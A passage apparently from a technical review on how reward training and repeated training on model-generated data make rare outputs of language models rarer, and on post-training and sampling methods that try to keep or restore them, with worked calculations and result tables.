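The combination was nearly as accurate as the trained version and covered more problems. Its lead over the trained version is statistically significant, but the 95% interval for its lead over the base version includes zero (−0.3 to 10.7 points). It also takes more compute per answer, since both versions run at every step. By contrast, sharpening the base model's distribution without any training raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about two points but solved fewer problems in eight attempts than ordinary sampling did (400 compared with 408).

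The combination's wider coverage on these problems doesn't make it a better human prior. Where the versions disagree, it always writes the trained version's token, so any text with a different token there has probability zero. Mixing whole answers did not improve coverage at k = 256, but if 8% of answers come from the base version, every output keeps at least 8% of its base probability, however much training has suppressed it.

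### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Someone who already has an example of the rare output can calculate its probability under the model without sampling, as in LeBrun and colleagues' experiment. But this gives the probability of only that wording, not the total across all wordings of the same idea.

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare idea by drawing from a different distribution in which the idea is common. Let M be the model, and let Q be the same model with a hint in its prompt. Each text x drawn from Q is given the value M(x)/Q(x), the ratio of its probabilities under M and Q, if it contains the idea, and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value is the probability that M produces the idea. The ratio corrects for the hint, because a text that Q produces a thousand times as often as M does counts for a thousandth as much. If half of the hinted texts contain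 the idea, and M(x)/Q(x) averages 1 in 50,000 among them, the idea has a probability of 1 in 100,000 without the hint. Sampling from M directly would take about 100,000 draws on average to produce it once.

The method works poorly for long texts, because the ratio is a product over every token and can vary enormously. If its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the effective sample size is about 37% of the number of texts drawn. With a standard deviation of 5, it is about one part in 70 billion, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a few texts. The estimate will also be too low in practice if the hint leads to only some of the ways of expressing the idea.

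Finding a good hint is also a problem. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) used five general instructions, such as asking what symmetry a problem has, to widen the range of solutions that a model tries. On Qwen3-4B, the instructions didn't increase the base model's pass@256. A hint that makes a particular rare idea common probably has to describe that idea, which requires someone to have had it already.

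Schaeffer and colleagues avoid the need for a hint by estimating how many problems have very small success rates, without identifying which ones. They fit a smooth curve to the success rates across a benchmark. Problems with no successes in n attempts have unknown rates, so the curve has to match only how many there are. They use the curve to predict pass@k for numbers of samples nobody has tried. On artificial data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a line to the observed pass@k values. The prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve below 1/n, where there are no observations. A benchmark in which a tenth of the problems were impossible could give the same data as one in which that tenth had a success rate of 1 in a million.

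### Lost outputs and moved probability

Cheng and colleagues also counted correct answers for individual problems, which lets us separate real changes from luck. If training had changed nothing, each correct answer would be equally likely to come from the original or the trained model. The chance that all m correct answers to a problem came from a given model would then be 1 in 2^m.

| Problem | Original model, correct out of 1,024 | Trained model, correct out of 1,024 | Chance if nothing had changed |
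|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, colouring an octagon | 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| AIME 2024, placing chips on a grid | 3 | 0 | 1 in 8 |
| AIME 2025, a recurrence | 0 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| AIME 2025, the area of a region | 0 | 24 | 1 in 17 million |
| CodeContests, switching on lamps | 0 | 74 | 1 in 10^22 |
| BoxNet, delivering three boxes (Gemma) | 0 | 749 | below 1 in 10^100 |
| CodeContests, summing differences | 375 | 0 | below 1 in 10^100 |

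The first two rows account for the whole drop in Qwen's coverage on AIME 2024, from 27 problems to 25. Even the larger of these two changes could easily occur by chance in a set of 30 problems, so neither is evidence of a loss. The AIME 2025 gain comes from one clear improvement and one that could be luck. In the clear case, the trained model gave many more correct answers, but the original could still have solved the problem up to 0.29% of the time. Training may therefore only have raised the probability of answers the original model could already produce. The same is true of the gains in factual recall, where the original models usually found the same answers within 256 attempts.

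The last row shows the clearest loss. The task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which a program can do quickly if it sorts the list first. The original Qwen model solved it 37% of the time, and one of its correct programs sorted the list. After training on maths and programming, every program the model wrote was too slow. Its success rate on this task fell by a factor of at least 125, even though its average accuracy on CodeContests rose from 20% to 32%. Across the benchmark, the original model solved 22 problems that the trained model never solved, and the trained model solved 12 that the original never did.

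The fall in Yue and colleagues' longer training run is also too large to dismiss as luck. The share of the 821 problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts dropped from 69.1% to 63.9%, a net loss of about 43 problems. The published figures don't include counts for each problem, so they don't show whether the correct answers became slightly too rare to appear within 256 attempts or thousands of times rarer.

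These tests can detect that an output has disappeared only if it was fairly common to begin with. If the trained model gives no correct answers, the original model must give at least five before the chance of such a split arising by accident falls below 5%. Five correct answers in 1,024 samples is a frequency of about 1 in 200. Testing for an idea that makes up one in a million of a base model's outputs would take about five million samples from each model and a reliable way to recognize the idea among them.

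## What does repeated training on synthetic data do to rare cases?

Language models write text that later models learn from. If a model produces a rare idea less often than people do, its successor learns from data in which the idea is scarcer, and may make it scarcer still. Researchers call text or images generated by a model "synthetic data", and they call the degradation of models trained on such data over several generations "model collapse". They use "model collapse" for several kinds of degradation, including the loss of rare cases, and much of the dispute about it comes from that ambiguity.

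### How resampling loses a rare event

Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a certain idea, and a model learns from 1,000 documents drawn at random. The chance that none of them contains the idea is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a model that matches the frequencies in its training data exactly will give the idea a probability of zero. Its output can't contain the idea, so a second model trained on that output can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain, even if each one fits its own data perfectly.

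The idea also appears twice in 18% of such samples and three or more times in 8%, so resampling makes its frequency vary without lowering the average of 1 in 1,000. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if each generation learns only from the one before, a single outcome eventually holds all the probability. The chance that a particular outcome does so equals its original frequency, so the idea would take over completely in one run in 1,000 on average and vanish in the rest.

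Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long items take to disappear when every generation draws as many samples as the original data held. Each occurrence of an item leaves one copy in the next sample on average, but 37% of the time it leaves none. The same happens to each copy in later generations, and the item disappears when no copies are left. Let s be the chance that a single occurrence still has copies after k generations. It starts at 1, and each generation replaces it with 1 − exp(−s). An item that occurred λ times in the original data survives k generations with a probability of about 1 − (1 − s)^λ.

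| Occurrences in the original data | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | practically certain | practically certain | 86% |

The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula. An idea found in one document in a million occurs 10,000 times in a corpus of ten billion documents, so resampling at that scale hardly threatens it. An idea found in a single notebook will probably vanish within two or three generations, however large the corpus. Suresh and colleagues checked their bounds on simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, generating a million tokens per generation, and found that the bounds held closely. They conclude that forgetting is slow, which is true of relatively frequent words and phrases but probably not of research ideas that only one or two people have written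 down.

### How a normal distribution shrinks

Continuous data behave similarly. When each generation is a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to n draws from the previous one, the variance shrinks by a fraction 1/n per generation on average. This happens because the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which is usually closer to the draws than the true mean is. With 100 draws per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each time and reaches 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

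Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Suresh and colleagues show that the variance itself still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1, and a long product of such factors usually shrinks. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance. The average stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few runs.

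| 100 draws per generation, after 100 generations | Average variance | Variance in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by n | 37% of the original | 13% |
| Dividing by n − 1 | 100% | 36% |

The time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to n, so with a million draws per generation it would take on the order of a million generations. But extreme values become rarer long before the variance nears zero. If the variance falls by only 10%, values more than four original standard deviations above the mean become about two and a half times rarer.

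### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, lowered its perplexity on that text from 115 to 34, where lower is better. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, in five runs with different random seeds.

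When no original data went into the later generations, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original data went into each generation, the damage was minor. Over the generations, the output contained more and more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more text that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about the architects of medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. LeBrun and colleagues found the same two errors in a single generation, with too little probability on rare sentences and too much on damaged ones.

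The experiment provides less evidence about sampling losses than its fame suggests, because the researchers generated text with beam search instead of sampling. Their beam search kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returned one of the most probable at the end. Even a perfect model would lose most of its rare outputs in one generation this way. The researchers also did not measure the probability of any particular kind of rare text.

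In a test of whether repetitive phrases explained the result, a penalty on repeated phrases made the later models worse and doubled perplexity compared with the original. The repetition was therefore not the cause, although pushing a model away from its most likely wording introduces errors of its own.

In March 2025, *Nature* published *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025), which changed one symbol in the theoretical part of the paper. The paper's general formula mixes output from the newest model, data from the previous generation and original data, and the printed text had set the wrong share to zero. In the corrected text, the mathematical examples use only the newest model's output. The correction doesn't change the experiments.

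### Truncated tails and slower learning

Developers rely on scaling laws, in which a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked how these laws change when a generator has cut off or thinned the tail of its data. They study a simple learner that is right about every item it has seen and wrong about all others. Item frequencies follow a power law, with the item at rank i appearing in proportion to i^(−β). The learner's error is the total probability of the items it hasn't seen, which falls as T^(−(β−1)/β) after T examples.

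Now suppose the generator produces only the k most common items. The learner's error becomes

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

up to constant factors. The second term doesn't contain T, so it sets a floor that more synthetic data can't lower. At β = 1.5, the items ranked beyond 10,000 make up about 0.8% of real cases. A learner whose generator stops at rank 10,000 gets all of these wrong, and after about a million examples, further synthetic data no longer help it.

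Some decoding settings are designed to cut the tail by deleting unlikely tokens, but a limited sample also cuts it. A generator that learned by counting from T₀ examples has examples of items only down to a rank of about T₀^(1/β), so a million examples give the same cut at about rank 10,000. By this argument, a model trained on another model's output can't learn much more of the tail than the other model had, however much output it trains on.

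A thinner tail slows learning without stopping it. If the synthetic data follow a power law with exponent β′ instead of the real data's β, the error falls as T^(−(β−1)/β′). With β = 1.5 and β′ = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 8 times when β′ = β. The paper describes a thinner tail as one with a smaller exponent, but in its formula a smaller exponent makes the tail longer, and learning slows only if β′ is larger than β.

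Dohmatob and colleagues also estimate that the error from lost items grows in proportion to the number of generations. The survival formula of Suresh and colleagues implies slower growth for a learner that counts occurrences. Ten rounds of resampling lose about as many items as a single sample 17% of the size. At β = 1.5, this raises the lost share by about 80%, whereas proportional growth would raise it tenfold.

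Their clearest experiment uses arithmetic, where the true frequency of every rare case is known. They trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For random pairs, the probability of a divisor k is proportional to 1/k², so a divisor of 30 comes up about once in 1,500 pairs. As the amount of real data grew, models learned new divisors in bursts. Models trained on the answers of an earlier model, which had itself learned from 300,000 examples, stopped improving and never learned some of the divisors that models trained on real data did. Losing these abilities is more serious than losing wordings. The experiment resembles research only in that the rare cases must be learned separately, and divisors are a much easier subject in most other respects.

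If a small fraction π of the examples is real, the error stays on its plateau only until the learner has seen about k^β/π examples. It then starts to fall again at the rate set by the real examples alone. With a cut at rank 10,000 and 1% real data, the plateau lasts until about 100 million examples, a million of them real. The result holds where each question has a single right answer and is weaker where answers vary.

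### Replacing real data or adding to it

In the chains described so far, the newest model's output mostly or entirely replaces the real data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic because existing data remain available after a model is trained. They compared replacement with accumulation, where each generation's synthetic data are added to the original data and all earlier synthetic data.

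For linear regression, they give exact formulas. Let d be the number of inputs, σ² the variance of the noise in the answers, and T the number of examples in each generation. The first model's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Under replacement, the nth model's error is n times as large, because the new noise in each round adds the same amount of error. Under accumulation, the noise from round i affects only a fraction 1/i of the data, so it adds 1/i² times the first model's error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error never grows by more than about 64%.

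They then trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Error on the original stories rose with each generation when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier data. This held for every model size and at sampling temperatures of 0.3 and 1. Training the replacement models on entirely synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, so the real data was needed to prevent it.

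The opposite conclusion comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who find that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also study regression. If a share p of the examples is synthetic and c² measures how far the synthetic answers deviate from the real ones, then with plenty of data the error is about

σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the total number of examples. The first term vanishes as n grows and the second doesn't. Their claim is thus that learning eventually stops, which is much milder than saying that 1% of synthetic data ruins a model. With p = 1% and c² = σ² = 1, the floor is 0.0001, and it matters only once there are around 10,000 examples per input. With p = 10% it matters at around 100.

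Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare each model with the first one, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse*, compare it with a model trained on the same amount of purely real data. Both conclusions can therefore be true of the same results, as in this example with d = 10, σ² = 1 and 1,000 examples per generation.

| Regression model | Error |
|---|---|
| First model, 1,000 real examples | 0.010 |
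| Tenth model, real data replaced | 0.101 |
| Tenth model, 1,000 real and 9,000 synthetic examples | 0.016 |
| A model with 10,000 real examples | 0.001 |

The two papers define collapse differently. The third model is only slightly worse than the first, so it avoids collapse by one definition, but it is fifteen times worse than the last, so it shows strong collapse by the other.

They also disagree about the generator. In the formula with the floor, the gap between synthetic and real answers stays fixed however much data there is. That fits a generator with a built-in distortion, such as a decoding rule that always deletes unlikely tokens. If developers sample faithfully from generators that improve as data grow, the gap and the floor both shrink. In the paper's language experiment, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters generated good-quality stories, and mixing them into the training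 data delayed the improvement from more data. The researchers expected a plateau later but had not observed one.

### Whether a bounded average protects the tail

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. A fourth is a change in the scaling law. The other four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole modes vanish or blur together, rare real data vanish, or the model begins to produce things unlike any real data.

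These definitions lead researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment with a face-generating network, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues also reinterpreted the preprint version of the OPT-125m experiment, in which perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting point. In their view, the experiment doesn't show an unlimited rise in error or a loss of modes or of rare data, and only the invented text qualifies as collapse. Their claim about rare data is hard to accept, because a steady drift towards text that the first model rated as probable is what we would expect to see if improbable text were being lost.

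Tail risk is the loss on improbable cases alone, as distinct from the average loss over all real data. A limit on the average loss only weakly limits tail risk. If the average loss is at most E, the average loss on cases that make up a fraction f of the data is at most E/f, so for cases that make up one in 1,000, the limit is 1,000 times looser.

The evidence for accumulation has several gaps on rare cases. In the regression proof, every generation reuses the original inputs and generates only new answers, so no input can go missing and the theorem can't be used to tell whether rare cases would be lost. The language experiments measured average loss, and their "real" data were stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written at a kindergarten reading level. Mixtral-8x7B wrote the stories in *Strong Model Collapse*, so both sets probably contain few of the rare cases found in human writing.

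Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at variety directly in only one experiment, and it showed a loss. They trained chains of image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the faces converged on a single type. Under accumulation, error rose much more slowly and the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. The accumulation chain had therefore begun to collapse by the tail definition, although it had avoided collapse by the researchers' own.

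A simple calculation shows the effects and limits of accumulation. Suppose each model learns from all the data available to it but writes a rare idea at only a fraction b of its rate in that data. The table gives the idea's average share of the training data after ten synthetic generations, each as large as the original dataset, relative to its share in the original.

| Rate at which each model reproduces the idea (b) | Real data replaced | Real data kept |
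|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 35% | 81% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 200% | 1,024 times as much | 6 times as much |

Keeping the real data makes the decline slow instead of exponential. But unless b is at least 100%, the share still falls towards zero as synthetic data accumulate, even though the original examples remain. This would barely affect the average loss.

With faithful generators (b = 100%), keeping the real data also ensures that no idea disappears from the training data. An idea that occurs once in the original data has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate instead, the chance that none of the ten synthetic datasets contains it is about 5%.

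The last row covers selection. People don't publish model output at random, and developers filter what they train on. If they pick out rare, excellent outputs, b can exceed 100% and the quality tail grows. If they discard whatever looks odd, b falls well below 100% for good and bad odd outputs alike. Small preferences compound because each generation inherits the effects of earlier ones. Suppose each generation samples at a temperature of 0.9, the next learns the resulting distribution perfectly, and two answers start with odds of 100 to 1. The odds are about 2,400 to 1 after five generations of replacement and over 500,000 to 1 after ten.

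Schaeffer and colleagues dismiss the fear that all variety will disappear. For a model that estimates probabilities by counting outcomes, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing this loss begin. But an item that occurs only a few times in those tokens can vanish much sooner, within a few generations if each model's output replaces the earlier data. They expect models to lose some rare data and modes but can't say how much or how fast, and they note that researchers had not yet connected definitions of model collapse other than average error to how data accumulate.

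### Diffusion models lose fine detail first

Besides sampling noise and imperfect learning, drift can come from the way diffusion models generate images. They start from random noise and remove it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early, which leaves a little noise in every image. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) prove in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that this leftover noise is enough to move a chain of models away from the data, even if each model learns perfectly and each generation receives fresh real data.

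In this setting, a share α of each generation's training data is real and the rest comes from the previous model. Over generations, the output converges to a fixed mixture in which a share α is real data blurred once, α(1 − α) is real data blurred twice, α(1 − α)² is real data blurred three times, and so on. When half the training data is real, three quarters of the output has been blurred at most twice. As the real share approaches zero, the output approaches pure noise.

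Each round pulls clusters towards the centre and widens narrow ones. With a deliberately large stopping time of 0.1, two equal clusters at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, stay distinct for 15 rounds and then merge into one. If each generation includes 10% real data, about 21% of the output has been through more than 15 rounds, compared with about 1 in 33,000 if it includes 50%. The size of the effect depends heavily on how early the developers stop the models. If the models stop a hundred times closer to the end, the clusters take more than 1,500 rounds to merge, and the merging would hardly affect the output even with 10% real data.

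Khelifa and colleagues also show that fine structure fades faster than coarse structure. They write the distribution as a sum of components, with low degrees capturing broad features such as the mean and spread, and higher degrees capturing finer ones such as separate peaks and the shape of the tails. One round with stopping time t multiplies a component of degree m by exp(−mt/2). With 10% real data and a stopping time of 0.1, the final mixture keeps about 49% of a component of degree 2 but only 13% of one of degree 10.

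The blurring moves each cluster without changing its total probability, so a cluster isn't lost just because it is rare. A rare cluster is lost when it merges with a larger neighbour, so the risk to a rare kind of image depends on its distance from common kinds as well as its frequency. Under resampling, the risk depends on the number of occurrences instead. Language models don't add noise to finished images, so the diffusion result doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that a small, constant distortion can compound even when real data keep being added.

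### How much synthetic text do current models learn from?

A base model can serve as a human prior only to the extent that people wrote its training data. Public estimates of the machine-written share are rough. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that ChatGPT was producing about 100 billion words a day, which implies about 0.1% of all the words people produced each day. A year at that rate comes to about 36 trillion words, or roughly 5% of the quadrillion tokens of public text that Schaeffer and colleagues cite. Most of those words went into private conversations and never reached the web, so the published share would have been much smaller. But ChatGPT is only one source, and people use such systems far more now than they did in early 2024.

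Synthetic text gets into training data by accident, but developers also generate it deliberately. TinyStories is entirely synthetic, and most of the worked examples in Olmo 3's post-training came from other models. Even data that developers pay people to write can be partly synthetic, because some crowdworkers have used language models to do the work. Meta trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, but those totals don't include a count of machine-written text. Schaeffer and colleagues expect real data to keep shrinking as a share of all available data, and consider it unclear whether that share will approach zero.

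The effect on a rare idea depends on how much of the training data is human and on how well the models reproduce the idea. If a constant share α of each generation's training data is human, and each model produces the idea at a fraction b of the rate in its own training data, the idea's share of the training data settles at α/(1 − (1 − α)b) times its share in human data.

| Human share of each generation's data | Models reproduce the idea at half the rate | Models never reproduce it |
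|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 95% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |

At the contamination levels the 2024 figures suggest, synthetic text would make a rare human idea at most a few per cent rarer in the training data. This is small compared with the tenfold or thousandfold changes that reward training can produce. Even if half of a base model's training data were synthetic, the idea would still appear half as often as it does in human writing. The loss becomes severe only if human text shrinks to a small minority of the training data, which is possible in narrow fields where people have written little and models write a great deal.

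A language model may also do better than this calculation predicts, because it can learn to distinguish human text from machine text by style, date or source. Given a prompt that looks like a page from a mathematician's notebook, it should then draw mainly on what mathematicians wrote. The regression models in *Strong Model Collapse* had no such clues, and researchers would have to test how much a real base model uses them.

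Developers who want a model to learn from human writing with less synthetic text mixed in can train it on text from before language models came into wide use. Shumailov and colleagues argue that this gives an advantage to whoever collected the web early, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading developers already hold such collections. But these collections contain no research published since then, which is a large gap for a system meant to propose new research.

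## Which training and sampling methods keep or restore rare outputs?

Post-training removes much of a model's variety, so researchers have tried changing the post-training objective, the data or the way they sample from the finished model. They mostly judge these methods by how much the answers vary. But a model meant to imitate people should give rare answers about as often as people do, so one that gives them too often also fails.

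### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues object that a single coefficient, β, controls both parts of the KL penalty. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, rewards entropy (how widely the trained model Q spreads its probability) with its own coefficient, α, and uses β only to penalize cross-entropy (how unlikely Q's outputs are under the base model B):

average reward + α · entropy(Q) − β · cross-entropy(Q, B)

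The best Q is proportional to B(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). If α = β, this is the usual tilted distribution.

A larger α weakens the majority's advantage. In the example where 80% of raters prefer one of two equally likely answers, the odds in favor of that answer are a million to one at α = β = 0.1. They fall to about 1,000 to 1 at α = 0.2 and to 4 to 1 at α = 1, which matches the raters' split.

However, a larger α also flattens the base model's probabilities. If two answers have equal rewards and the base model makes one a million times as likely as the other, ordinary reward training keeps that ratio. With β = 0.1, Soft Preference Learning cuts it to 1,000 at α = 0.2 and to about 4 at α = 1. Rare good answers become more common, but so do rare bad ones that the reward doesn't penalize, so the method restores variety but not the proportions found in human outputs.

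Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat every other decoding method they tried. Quality still fell at high settings of α, but most of the text did not become nonsense.

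The models also got up to 128 attempts at maths problems. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but on the hardest school maths problems, those a comparison model needed more than 64 attempts to solve, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%.

### Dividing the reward by an outcome's probability

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to common outcomes getting larger training updates than rare ones. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. An outcome that appears a tenth as often as another with the same original reward then gets ten times the scaled reward, which offsets its lower frequency.

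In their simplified model, a score z determines each outcome's probability p. If r is the outcome's reward and R is the sum of all the rewards, z changes at the rate r − p · R. The change stops when p = r/R, so outcomes end up occurring in proportion to their rewards. The algorithm divides each reward by p, and it has to treat that divisor as a fixed number. Otherwise, the average of r/p would always be R, and training would have nothing to improve.

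If the training target makes each output's probability proportional to its reward, that probability does not depend on how often people produce the output. Two correct answers with equal rewards end up equally common, even if people give one a thousand times as often. The target also gives excellent outputs only a small advantage. If a million mediocre plans each earn 0.1 and one brilliant plan earns 1, the brilliant plan gets about one part in 100,000 of the probability. Adding a KL penalty gives a compromise between this target and the base model.

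In practice, the algorithm estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a small group of samples. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 seldom appears in a group of 16. When it does, its estimated probability is at least 1 in 16, so its reward is multiplied by at most 16 instead of 1,000. Sinha and colleagues also set a minimum for the estimate to keep training stable. Their best setting on one task used groups of 16 and a minimum of 0.2, which limits the multiplier to 5. The correction is therefore weak for very rare outcomes, and it works only when outcomes repeat. Two research plans almost never have the same wording, so someone would first have to sort them into categories.

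The method did very well on tasks with countable outcomes. The first three rows of the table show the share of all valid hypotheses that each model found. The other rows show how many different molecules scored above a threshold within 10,000 evaluations for the SYNTH task and 5,000 for ALL-AMIDE.

| Task | Standard method | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
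| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 61% |
| SYNTH, reward above 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| SYNTH, reward above 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, reward above 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, reward above 0.85 | 0 | 20 |

The molecule results come closest to testing rare, high-quality outputs, since on ALL-AMIDE the standard method found only about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations. But they count molecules found while the model was still training, so they show that the method searches well without showing whether it preserves the frequency of rare outputs.

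A smaller experiment points to another limit. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. With inverse probability scaling, the model reached both end points but settled on a few routes to each. This could matter in mathematics, where the new idea is often the route to a theorem.

### Preference data with several good answers

DPO normally trains on the best and worst answers in a pool, which teaches the model to favour a single answer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's formula but changes the pairs. Its method, DivPO, scores a pool of answers, then marks the most unusual answer within a set margin of the top score as preferred and the most ordinary of the low-scoring answers as rejected. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, made of infrequent words, or judged different by another language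 model.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked 10,000 times for a random person's first name, birthplace and job, it named more than 10% of the people Astrid. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) raised the share of distinct values by up to 30% compared with the original model and up to 46% compared with DPO, with no loss in average quality according to a reward model. On a story task, variety rose by 75% and the win rate stayed about the same. But the score for distinct values is highest when every name is different, which is true of no real population, so a model could improve its score by moving further from the human distribution.

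DivPO can only choose from answers that appear in its pool. In a pool of 100, the size used for the stories, an answer with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 appears about 10% of the time. If that answer scores well enough, DivPO is likely to prefer it, so training over many prompts could make rare good answers more common. DivPO does not prefer an unusual idea that gets too low a score from the reward model.

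Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, apply a similar idea to agents that do tasks with many steps, such as moving through a grid or shopping online. They return to a point partway through a successful run, ask a larger model for up to three different next actions, and play each one out to see whether it succeeds. Training then ranks successful actions above failed ones and sets target odds for choosing among the successful ones. By default, the target is the square root of the starting model's odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1.

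The measures were success and the number of distinct successful strategies per attempt, averaged over three benchmarks. A value of 0.40 on the second measure means 8 distinct successful strategies in 20 attempts.

| Model | Success rate | Distinct successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO at temperature 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| DivPO, better of two adapted versions | 69% | 0.33 |
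| Direct Diversity Optimization | 76% | 0.40 |

DivPO did little better than DPO here, although Ko and colleagues had adapted it to a setting it wasn't designed for. On one benchmark, they also tried keeping the starting model's odds unchanged, which is closest to what a human prior requires. Changing the odds gave more variety. Taking the square root of those odds produced the most, with 0.52 distinct successes per attempt, compared with 0.48 for equal odds and 0.42 for unchanged odds. The alternatives also came from a larger model instead of from people.

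*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) is further evidence that training for variety can help later selection. It reports that, on a question-answering task, the best of three answers scored 0.779 after such training and 0.741 after ordinary reward training. Tripling the ordinary method's training samples raised its score only to 0.763.

### Fine-tuning on many human answers

Of these training methods, only supervised fine-tuning on human answers targets the human distribution itself. Skobelev and colleagues used it to bring their four small models closer to human variety on the opinion surveys. Each training example described a demographic group, asked a question and gave a respondent's answer. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median collision ratio was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller datasets could move a model further from that level. One model's ratio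 started at 0.99, almost exactly human, and rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

Median total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical, fell from 32–76% before fine-tuning to 6–11% afterwards. For respondents whose answers the models hadn't trained on, median collision ratios were between 1.01 and 1.08.

This is good evidence for common answers but almost none for rare ones. Removing an answer that one person in 1,000 gives would change total variation by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the remaining error. Some groups also had as few as 60 respondents, and a group that small has only a 6% chance of including anyone who gives that answer.

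The theorem connecting prediction error to variety weakens for long texts, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. It gives no useful guarantee once the total exceeds 1, so for a text of 500 tokens the average KL divergence per token would have to stay below 0.002. The programming experiment compared the structure of all programs that parsed, whether or not they solved the problem, so it doesn't show whether quality held up.

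### Raising the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature flattens the distribution that reward training sharpened, but no temperature restores the base model's distribution. The trained model's distribution is the product of the base model's probabilities and a reward term, and a higher temperature reduces differences in both. The base model's distribution can be recovered by sampling from the base model directly.

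Language models also apply temperature to each token separately, so raising it adds nonsense. Suppose one sensible token has 99% of the probability and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the other 1% evenly. At temperature 1.2, the nonsensical tokens together get 9%, and at 1.4 they get 34%. Slocum and colleagues show a story, written by a DPO model at temperature 1.4, that breaks down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning avoids much of this because it adjusts the probability of whole texts. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that raising the temperature sharply reduced the quality of their invented people.

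How much a higher temperature hurts performance depends on the task. Ko and colleagues say it increases variety but lowers success, yet in their results, raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 lowered success by only one percentage point. Their agents' text only has to contain a valid action, so odd wording may matter less.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

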